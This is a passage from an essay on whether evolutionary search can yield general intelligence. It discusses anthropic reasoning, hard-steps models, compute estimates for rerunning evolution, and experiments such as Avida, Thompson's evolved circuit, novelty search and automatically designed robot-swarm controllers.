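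Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose another rule, which multiplies the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person at random from all observers. Adding more civilisations raises the first number and lowers the second by the same factor, so the number of civilisations has little effect on the result, provided the universe is large enough to contain observers even if civilisations are rare. They apply the rule to the early appearance of life on Earth and conclude that life could still be very rare elsewhere. If they are right, showing that intelligence evolves easily requires evidence beyond our own existence.

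### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Such evidence can come from traits that our own ancestors did not need. Suppose echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and we initially consider these equally likely. Finding echolocating bats on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Observers can exist without bats, so a selection effect doesn't explain why we find them.

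Intelligence also evolved in animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to. Salamon and colleagues also cite parrots as an example, and infer that complex learning evolves relatively easily from a flatworm-like start.

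They draw a similar lesson from brain size, which correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, more tissue of the same kind should add little. They compare such a collection to a phone book, where no simple edit to the first half produces the numbers in the second. The correlation suggests that evolution could raise intelligence by adding more of an existing structure, which a fairly simple mutation can do. It is weaker evidence than convergence, though, because a larger brain might also hold more unrelated tricks.

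All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and nervous systems seem to have evolved only once. They may also have inherited less visible advantages. Eyes, for example, have evolved perhaps 40 times, but animals with eyes all use proteins called opsins and share some regulatory genes, such as PAX6, that their common ancestor already had. The wormlike ancestor may have had a feature equally important for intelligence, and that feature may have been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve.

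Convergent evolution has not produced human-level intelligence in any other living species. This is only weak evidence that the last stretch from clever animals to humans is hard, because the first species to develop technology may drive its rivals extinct or occupy their niche. Shulman and Bostrom add that a clever animal's brain may work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as chess programs beat people at chess without leading to general intelligence.

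Slides published by MIRI list three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily from a flatworm, or it may be a hard step from a crow or a chimpanzee. Or the ancestral brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and we descend from it for that reason. Convergence mainly rules out a great barrier between the first nervous systems and crows. That is still useful to an engineer, because learning, memory and tool use appeared during that stretch.

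### Hard steps

The dates of the main events in evolution are another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life had taken about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, roughly half the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reconstruct his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter saw no connection between the two processes, so it would be a coincidence if they usually took about the same time. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime to evolve, so most planets run out of time, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

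Carter proposed that the path to intelligence includes one or more hard steps, each necessary and each unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing one such step by time t is roughly proportional to t. If n steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the fraction that have succeeded by time t is therefore

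$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

Suppose that Earth's habitable period is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, so that t/T is 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that finish at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |

A handful of hard steps fits Earth's history well, while dozens would make our arrival surprisingly early. Carter first proposed one or two, because he thought Earth would remain habitable for another 5 billion years. He revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

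This method can count hard steps but can't measure how hard they are. Hanson explained why with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If we look only at people who succeed, the three hardest locks take about the same time, typically 0.2 or 0.3 hours each. So would a lock that takes a million years on average. Its chance of opening is tiny but nearly constant from minute to minute, so when it does open within the hour, the time it took doesn't show how unlikely that was.

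Shulman and Bostrom use the model to argue that hundreds of hard steps could not have fitted into Earth's history, and that there was probably no more than one in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. But even one hard step could make repeating evolution impractical.

Mills and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2025, doubt that there were any hard steps at all. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Biologists often treat these as improbable because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations:

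- **Lost evidence.** An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic compartments from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did so. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably think that this had happened only once.
- **Competition.** The first organisms to make a breakthrough may occupy the available niche and prevent others from following.
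- **A changed environment.** A successful organism can destroy the conditions that made its own origin possible. Life may have begun without oxygen, and photosynthesis then filled the air with it.

Mills and colleagues also explain why humans arrived so late. Humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 9% of Earth's history. On this account, intelligence evolved fairly soon after the planet became suitable for it. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

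Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that oxygen might explain any one of the delays but not the overall pattern. The major transitions are roughly evenly spaced, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time that Earth has left. Hard steps predict both facts, which would otherwise be a coincidence. He also asked why the universe looks empty if nothing on the path to a technological species is unlikely. The spacing gives some support to hard steps, but researchers already knew the dates when they proposed the steps, and the gaps range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years. The universe could equally look empty because something stops civilisations from spreading after they appear.

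For an engineer, what the hard steps were matters more than how many there were. An engineer can write software without reinventing photosynthesis or the complex cell, or waiting for oxygen to build up in the atmosphere. If Earth needed luck only for steps like these, evolution on a computer could start with nervous systems and would not need the same luck.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that the two great barriers were the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it. Cells, for example, read their genes with machinery that they build from instructions in those same genes, so the code and its reader had to develop together. This is the difficult kind of search from the previous section, in which several features help only in combination. If language was such a barrier,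 it lies between the intelligence of crows and that of people, where convergence provides no evidence that the step is easy. But language already exists, so builders can give it to a machine instead of waiting for it to evolve again.

### The cost of running evolution again

Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition. The best-known estimate for evolution is in a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wanted to predict when AI would transform the world. One of the report's methods, the "evolution anchor", assumes that developing such an AI would take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation in full. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds.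 At any moment about 10²¹ animals were alive, most of them tiny creatures like nematode worms, and each brain performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives

$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

By comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% and treated it mainly as an upper bound. Another of the report's anchors counts only the computation one human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the evolution anchor because it leaves out evolution's search and counts only the learning of one brain which that search produced.

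Shulman and Bostrom had earlier made a higher estimate by counting neurons. They assigned each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, then multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gave 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would also have to run a billion times faster than life, so it would need

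$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}\ \text{FLOP per second}.$$

Over the year this adds up to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, some 3,000 times Cotra's total. Their estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the model of neurons was, although their own inputs seem to put the lower end at about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Even after a century of improvement at the rate then recent, it would have reached only about 10³¹.

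Sempere's main objection to Cotra's figure is that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. A program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player, and evolving animals need something to see, eat and run away from. How much this adds depends on how many worlds must be simulated. Sempere estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. One such world running for the whole of evolution would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible beside Cotra's 10⁴¹. If each of the 10²¹ animals needed its own world, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸.

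A commenter on Sempere's post thought that very simple games might be enough if the animals played them for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom also doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. They are probably right, but nobody knows how simple the environment can be before general intelligence stops being an advantage.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected this and other criticisms. Several of them come with alternative totals:

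| Method | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's count of animal brains | 10⁴¹ |
| The same, with an allowance for selection effects | Up to 10⁴⁷ |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth, converted to computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| The same sunlight, converted at the efficiency of a human brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| The same sunlight, converted at the efficiency of a whole human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
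| A simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

The sunlight estimates measure how much computing living things could have done with the available energy. Simulating a living thing on a computer can take far more arithmetic than the living thing itself performs, so the agreement between Cotra's figure and the two lowest ones offers little reassurance.

Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the main error was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real improvement was closer to 200%. The evolution anchor was not the cause, since keeping only the anchor based on the human brain would have barely changed the forecast. The computation a task requires depends heavily on the method, so a total for natural selection can't be a fixed measure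 of how much intelligence requires.

### How fast evolution can search

Readers of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about how efficient natural selection is. One of them, Jeff, objected that Yudkowsky kept understating evolution's speed because his mathematics applied only to asexual reproduction. Citing a textbook by the physicist David MacKay, Jeff said that sexual reproduction speeds up the search by a factor proportional to the square root of the genome's length.

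We can see where the square root comes from by imagining a genome with a million sites, each with either a good or a bad variant. Without sex, a lineage improves only through new mutations. As it gets fitter, a larger share of these are harmful, so it can't tolerate many at once. Sex reshuffles variants that are already in the population. If about half of them are good, the number a child receives is like the number of heads in a million coin tosses, which typically differs from half a million by about 500. If only the better half of the children reproduce, the next generation gains about 400 good variants on average. A genome 100 times as long would gain about ten times as many.

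Some children also inherit many bad variants together, so a single death can remove several of them. Yudkowsky accepted this but was not convinced that MacKay had settled the matter. He wanted to reconcile the result with other published limits on the speed of evolution, and he distinguished between adding good variants to one genome and changing how common they are across a population. He also said that he had based his estimate of evolution's slowness on Earth's history, not on a calculation.

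Jeff was right about the mathematics, but the speed-up depends on MacKay's generous assumption that each good variant helps by itself, whatever the others are, so a search can build on them one at a time. When variants help only in combination, reshuffling can break up a good set as easily as it creates one. Sex therefore speeds up the kind of search that was already fairly easy.

Yudkowsky's appeal to history is also sound on the question of how much search is needed. Most of our animal ancestors reproduced sexually, so the historical totals already include whatever advantage sex provided. An engineer can't deduct that advantage a second time, and one who relied on mutation alone might do worse than nature.

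### What an engineer could do differently

An engineer could still avoid much of the trial and error that evolution needed. Natural selection has no foresight, so animals keep being born with mutations that have always been lethal, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. Engineers can learn from such failures. Natural selection also favours whatever leaves more offspring, and a better brain often doesn't make up for the extra food and slower growth it requires. Much of the selection on animals comes instead from the contest between immune systems and parasites. An engineer can reward problem-solving directly and make the tests harder in small stages, which supplies intermediate steps that nature may have lacked.

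The genome's small size may also make the search easier. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which fit in 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution searched for compact instructions for growing a brain that can learn, rather than specifying every connection, and engineers can try to do the same. But these instructions work only with a cell that can read them and a body that can develop from them, so engineers would need substitutes for both.

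The genome also shows that evolution can't have been a blind search. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 possible sequences of that length. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, so evolution tested almost none of the sequences and must have relied on stepping stones for most of the way. But with that many creatures, it could also have made some very large jumps. At the odds used in the previous section, where each feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, 10³⁰ trials are enough to find ten features that are useless until all of them are present. Evolution could make a few jumps of that size, and no engineer could, because it had a billion years and a planet of bodies and surroundings that nobody had to supply.

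Shulman and Bostrom thought that better methods might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no way to narrow this down. Reducing Cotra's total by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶ FLOP, or ten trillion times the computation that trained GPT-3. Reducing it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which a modest home computer could finish in under six hours. The evolution of brains is excellent evidence that search can produce general intelligence, but it rules out almost none of this range.

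## Experiments with evolution and automatic design in artificial worlds

Researchers can rerun artificial evolution with one condition changed, which nobody can do with the evolution of brains. Since the 1990s, they have set up searches to produce whole-system behaviour that nobody had derived from the system's parts. The experiments are small, but in them, unlike in the history of life, we can count failures as well as successes.

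### Simpler rewards in Avida

Avida is a software world of self-copying programs that mutate and compete for processing time. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a function that needs many instructions can evolve.

Each population began with 3,600 identical copies of a hand-written program. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. A program that performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings earned extra processing time, which let it copy itself faster. The hardest function was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. Building EQU takes at least five NANDs, more than any of the other functions. The rewards rose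 with difficulty, from doubling a program's speed for the simplest functions to multiplying it by 32 for EQU.

Lenski and colleagues then withdrew some or all of the rewards for the simpler functions and kept everything else the same.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
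| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, an average of about 21.5 million each, compared with 12 million when every function earned a reward. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write has 19 instructions. With 26 instructions to choose from, there are about 8 × 10²⁶ sequences of that length, so a search with nothing to guide it towards EQU had little chance of finding it.

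The researchers also traced one successful lineage change by change. EQU appeared at the 111th step, in a program of 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed the function. All but one of the 35 were already in place before the program could perform EQU, and 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. This matters for Loosemore's argument about missing mechanisms, because a mind that would collapse if it lost any one of its odd parts could still have acquired them one at a time.

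Just before EQU appeared, a change disabled the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change, EQU disappeared. The same thing happened in two of the other 22 successful populations, so a search that rejected every change that lowered fitness would have missed some of the routes to EQU.

An obvious objection is that the researchers rewarded functions they knew could serve as components of EQU. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that their experiment showed what happens without them. This defends the theory well, but an engineer still has to know which partial abilities to reward. The set of rewards doesn't have to be complete, however. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of withdrawing one or two of the simpler rewards, with ten populations each, and at least one population evolved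 EQU in every case (middle row of the table). But any competent programmer can write EQU, so the experiment doesn't test whether a search can go beyond what its designers understand.

### A circuit with disconnected parts

An experiment by the engineer Adrian Thompson is a better test of that. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he used artificial evolution to design a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He ran it on a reconfigurable chip, a grid of cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset at any time. He used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

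The task would be trivial with a clock to time the tones, but he didn't provide one. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones' cycles last about 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task couldn't be done without a clock.

The search started from 50 random settings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. Each new generation kept the best setting unchanged and filled the other 49 places with mutated and recombined offspring, mostly from the better scorers. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. By then the computer had run about 200,000 tests in a space of roughly 10⁵⁴² possible settings. The whole experiment, including a further 900 generations, took two to three weeks on an ordinary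 desktop computer while Thompson worked on something else.

Thompson then looked for cells that he could hold at a constant value without affecting the circuit, and found that he could do this with all but 32. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant, and severely so for one of them. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

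These cells closely resemble the odd mechanisms in Loosemore's concept-builder story. Thompson's circuit shows that such mechanisms exist, and that a search will use them if nothing prevents it. But Loosemore thought that finding the missing mechanism might take as long as evolution did, whereas Thompson's guided search found an odd mechanism in weeks. The circuit also gives no reason to think that intelligence needs such mechanisms. Telling two tones apart doesn't need them, since an engineer who can use a clock can design an orderly circuit to do it.

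Engineers later probed the circuit and found that the disconnected cells influence it because they sit beside or on the path of signals whose timing is critical. They could model most of the circuit but never identified the physical effect by which it registers how long a pulse has lasted. Even so, they could show that the circuit returns to the same stable state during every cycle of the input, so it is very unlikely to go wrong after a long period of normal operation. Wilson wanted this sort of limited guarantee for an AI's goals, and the engineers reached it without fully explaining the circuit.

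Thompson's circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C that it had experienced during evolution, but began to make mistakes outside it. When Thompson loaded the best settings onto a different corner of the same chip, their score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations removed the remaining errors. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, which might make a general solution easier to evolve than a specialised one.

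Thompson did not need a theory of the circuit, but he did need a good test. His earlier attempts failed because he scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise the score.

### When the reward points the wrong way

A test that rewards small improvements can also mislead a search. A robot in a maze that is rewarded for getting closer to the exit may get stuck in a dead end right beside the exit, because every way out first leads farther away. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and compare them to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them free.

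Lehman and Stanley proposed a method called novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. In a maze, it rewards a robot for going somewhere earlier robots haven't been. Once a dead end is familiar, reaching it is no longer rewarded, and the search moves on. Novelty search evolved robots that solved the maze in significantly fewer tests than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. In harder mazes, the search that rewarded closeness almost always failed, while novelty search nearly always succeeded. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged walker, and those evolved by novelty search walked significantly further than those selected for walking far.

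Novelty search works partly because many different controllers produce the same behaviour. Thousands of them may drive into the same wall, and the search needs to reward that only once. Because the simple behaviours run out, the search also tends to move on to more complicated ones.

But someone has to decide what counts as a different behaviour. Describing a robot by where it goes suits an enclosed maze, because the maze has a limited number of places and one of them is the exit. If we described the robot by the exact sequence of its wheel movements, nearly every robot would be novel and the search would have little direction. Lehman and Stanley found that the method still worked when they made the description more detailed, though they said the method was no panacea. For a general intelligence, nobody has a short list of behaviours to work through, and almost all the new things a system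 could do are useless.

Lehman and Stanley argue more broadly that the more ambitious a goal is, the less likely a straightforward measure of progress is to lead to it. The rewards in Avida worked because the simpler functions were steps towards EQU.

### Self-replicators in random soups

In some experiments, nobody sets a goal or reward. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. The programs used a language with ten instructions that let them read and overwrite their own code. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result, cut it in half and returned both halves to the soup.

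In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers concluded that self-replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves and one another. They did not think the self-replicators had been present at the start, because only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. The takeovers also did not depend on random mutation, since about half the runs without mutation still had one.

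That conclusion has not held up well. The 2024 experiments could detect a self-replicator only once it had spread. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which two members of the 2024 team co-wrote, uses a direct test for self-replication to count how many programs different methods go through before the first self-replicator appears.

| Method | Average number of programs tested |
|---|---|
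| Choose every byte at random | 29 million |
| Let programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Choose at random, but make about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but treat the number 64 as an instruction too | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because a program can then more easily start reading and writing at matching places in the two halves. So a little knowledge about the language sped up random sampling about 300-fold, far more than interaction did. Once a self-replicator existed, it still needed interaction to spread.

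Random sampling works here because self-replicators can be short. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had also found self-replicating programs by random search, in the language Lisp. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of the language Forth that allows a one-byte self-replicator, and self-replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest one they could write took 60 bytes, and none appeared in billions of executions. None appeared in a variant that allows a 25-byte one either. Self-replicators are possible in both languages, which can express any computation, and when the researchers inserted one by hand, it often took over.

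### Robot swarms

The experiments closest to the dispute between Loosemore and his critics use swarms of small robots. The goal is a collective result, such as all the robots gathering in one place, but engineers can program only the individual robots. No general method exists for deriving the individual program from the desired collective behaviour, so engineers usually work by trial and error.

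Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, tested whether a computer could design control software for a robot swarm as well as people could. They used 20 e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that can sense nearby obstacles, light, the colour of the floor, and other robots within 70 centimetres. The swarm had two minutes for each task, in a walled arena of about five square metres.

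Five doctoral students with about two years' experience of swarm robotics each invented a task, without knowing which design methods would compete:

- Gather in a white shelter that is open on only one side.
- Spread out to form a connected network that covers as much area as possible.
- Cover the arena while staying off three black circles.
- Cover a white square and line the edge of a black circle.
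- Gather on a black circle, using a light and a white circle as landmarks.

The students then acted as the human designers, and each spent four hours on each of two tasks that other students had invented. They could write any program they liked for one task, but for the other they could only combine twelve ready-made modules, which people had written before anyone chose the tasks. Six modules are behaviours: explore, stop, go towards the light, go away from it, approach other robots and move away from them. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as reaching a black floor or having many neighbours. A controller built from these modules could have at most four states, each running one behaviour, with up to four ways out of each state. For example, a robot might approach its neighbours until it reaches a black floor, stop there, and start moving again with a certain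 probability.

Three automatic methods competed with the students. Each could run 200,000 simulations per task, which took two to three hours on a cluster of computers.

| Designer | What it could build | How it searched |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | A neural network with 50 adjustable numbers | Kept the best 20 of 100 networks and mutated them |
| Vanilla | Combinations of the twelve modules | Sampled combinations at random and dropped the losers early |
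| Chocolate | Combinations of the twelve modules | Did the same in rounds, sampling close to the previous survivors |
| Restricted students | Combinations of the twelve modules | Trial and error, watching the simulation |
| Unrestricted students | Any program | Trial and error, watching the simulation |

Nobody could adjust the resulting programs before they went onto the real robots. In the first study, which did not include Chocolate, each program had ten runs per task. Across the five tasks combined, the restricted students did best and Vanilla came second. EvoStick and the unrestricted students did significantly worse than both.

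Francesca and colleagues reasoned that if people could do better than Vanilla with the same modules, the fault had to be in how Vanilla searched. They built Chocolate, which differs from Vanilla only in using earlier results to guide its search. In a second study on the same tasks, Chocolate did significantly better overall than both Vanilla and the restricted students. It clearly outperformed the students on the two gathering tasks and did about as well as they did on the network and black-circle tasks.

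This was the first controlled experiment in which an automatic method beat human designers of robot swarms, though the win was narrow. Five students from one laboratory don't represent all swarm engineers, and they might have done better with more than four hours. Each task had only one restricted designer, so one person's poor performance could affect the result for a whole task. The researchers also introduced Chocolate after seeing the results on these five tasks, though they changed only the search method. Later comparisons with people have also been small. *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024), in which some robots had to herd others, included three human designers.

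### Why the modules mattered

Both the students and Francesca and colleagues had expected the students to do better when they could write anything. The researchers explained the result by the "reality gap", the unavoidable difference between a simulation and the real world. A designer who can build anything will sometimes build something that works only because of a quirk of the simulator. Twelve simple modules leave much less room for this. The researchers compare it to overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible model fits the accidents of its data and then predicts badly. *AutoMoDe*, the paper that introduced the approach, describes the modules as an "injected bias". The researchers also point out that people can read the resulting controllers, which helps anyone who has to vouch for one.

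EvoStick's results fit this explanation. Its swarms did poorly on real robots in the shelter task, and in four of its runs at covering the square and lining the circle, at least one target had no robots on it at the end. But EvoStick was among the best at forming a network, so the modules didn't help on every task.

In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested whether EvoStick was simply too crude a form of evolution. They compared EvoStick and Chocolate with three of the most advanced methods for evolving neural networks, in several versions. They ran every method ten times on each of five tasks, with the same simulator and the same number of simulations. In simulation, the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better. On real robots, they did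 at best slightly better than robots that wandered at random, and the advanced methods had no advantage over EvoStick. Chocolate's performance fell much less between simulation and real robots.

The randomly wandering robots did about as well in reality as in simulation, so the simulator wasn't especially bad. But simulated robots slid along walls and past each other where real ones got stuck, and no two real robots were exactly alike. The neural networks had come to rely on details that the simulator got wrong. Thompson's circuit also relied on accidental details, but his search ran on the real chip, so those details were physically present until he moved the circuit.

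In both studies, search did better with some human understanding built in. People had to know which simple behaviours would be useful to a robot and how to program each one, but they didn't have to work out how 20 robots would behave together. This is close to Loosemore's theoretical psychology. The least transparent controllers were the ones that failed outside the conditions tested during the search, which supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of designs that nobody understands.

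Engineers have sometimes derived a swarm's behaviour more directly. Francesca and colleagues cite researchers who designed clustering and stick-pulling behaviours for swarms of up to ten robots, using equations for the rates at which robots meet and act. In other work, researchers described single robots with equations containing random terms and used these to derive an equation for the whole swarm, though they had not tried this on real robots. Local rules and global behaviour can therefore sometimes be linked mathematically, but most of these methods apply only to particular tasks, and others need extensive expert knowledge.

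The swarms are also simpler than the systems Loosemore had in mind. Of his four features, the robots running Chocolate's controllers have nonlinearity but very little of the other three. The controller's only memory is its current state, which is one of four. The robot doesn't learn during a run, and it treats all its neighbours alike. Success with these robots therefore doesn't refute his claim about systems with all four features.

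It is also unclear how complex a task the approach can handle. The 2022 paper *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* expresses doubt that evolved neural networks can handle the complexity of realistic applications, mainly because of the reality gap. Hasselmann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have achieved harder tasks only with human intervention. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* describes the usual process, in which someone looks at the result, changes the settings and reruns the search until satisfied. The outcome then depends on that person's skill, as it does in manual design.

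### Searching for lifelike behaviour

Rewards are especially hard to write for behaviour that people can recognise but can't define. Researchers have recently used foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data, to recognise such behaviour. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) introduced ASAL, which lets a user describe a target in words. A model that relates pictures to text scores how well images of a simulation match the description, and the computer adjusts the simulation's settings to raise the score.

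With ASAL, researchers found unusual flocking patterns in Boids, a simulation of birds that respond to their neighbours, and new self-organising cells in Lenia, a system related to the Game of Life. They also found grid rules that, like Conway's, keep producing new patterns. So a search can go part of the way from a wanted pattern back to a rule, a step that Loosemore thought nobody could make by derivation. The small search space helps. If a cell's next state depends only on its present state and its number of live neighbours, there are 2¹⁸ rules, or about 262,000, and a computer can try them all.

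*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines this with the idea behind novelty search. It uses foundation models to keep steering a simulation towards something new, instead of towards one fixed description. This partly settles how to decide what counts as different, because the model has learned from many images which differences people notice. But the method measures only appearance. A pattern can look alive without being able to do anything, and intelligence is harder to recognize in an image than flocking is.

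### The distance to general intelligence

All these searches were for small designs. The settings of Thompson's circuit would fit in 225 bytes, about a three-millionth of the space the human genome would need. The evolved neural networks had 50 adjustable numbers, and Chocolate's controllers had at most four states.

The tests were also quick. Thompson could score a circuit in five seconds, and a swarm finished its task within two minutes. A test of general intelligence would have to cover many subjects and give the candidate time to learn them. If each test took a day, the 200,000 tests that Thompson's search needed would take more than 500 years if run one after another. Researchers would need either many computers or a quick test that predicts the result of the long one.

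None of the circuits or robot controllers learned while doing their jobs. Chocolate can handle different tasks without modification, which is a kind of generality, but it has to design a new controller for each one. That generality comes partly from the people who chose modules suited to what these robots can do. Francesca and colleagues left open whether the search would still work with many more modules. To search for a mind this way, researchers would first have to decide what the modules should be, and Loosemore worried that they would leave out the ones that matter.

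## How engineers found working designs in other complex systems

People have engineered some complex systems for decades, and the records show roughly what search and understanding each contributed. This section starts with the Game of Life because Loosemore chose it as his example.

### Two ways to get a set of rules

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann came close to working back from a wanted behaviour to the rules, which Loosemore thought Conway could not have done. Von Neumann wanted a grid of cells that could carry out any computation. Conway told Thomas (2002), in *Games, Life and the Game of Life*, that whenever von Neumann wanted an ability such as sending messages, he added a few more states to the cells to provide it. The resulting design had 29 states per cell and a very long table of rules. It worked, and Gardner reports that von Neumann proved that a pattern of about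 200,000 cells could copy itself.

Conway wanted the same power from much simpler rules, so he planned to choose a system that behaved in interesting ways and then learn to program it. He compared this to wiring up a warehouse of electronic parts at random, then pressing buttons and watching the lights until you discover how to make it add. He and his colleagues tried rules during tea and coffee breaks for over two years. Under most rules, patterns either exploded or died out, so the group adjusted the balance of births and deaths until a typical pattern did neither. Once they had Life's rules, they stopped experimenting and began to build. Within weeks they had nearly all the logic gates they needed, but no source of gliders to use as signals. Conway "sort of advertised for it" through Gardner's column, which offered $50 for a pattern that grows forever.

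Engineers can design local rules to produce a chosen behaviour, but von Neumann's rules were very complicated. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argued that traditional engineering almost always gives rules at least as complicated as the behaviour they produce. Someone who built a mind this way would have to add machinery for each ability separately.

### The glider gun and the long gaps

In *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* (2025), Wolfram studied the Game of Life patterns that enthusiasts have named and recorded. He distinguished construction, in which a person arranges parts to achieve a goal, from search, in which a computer tests many candidates.

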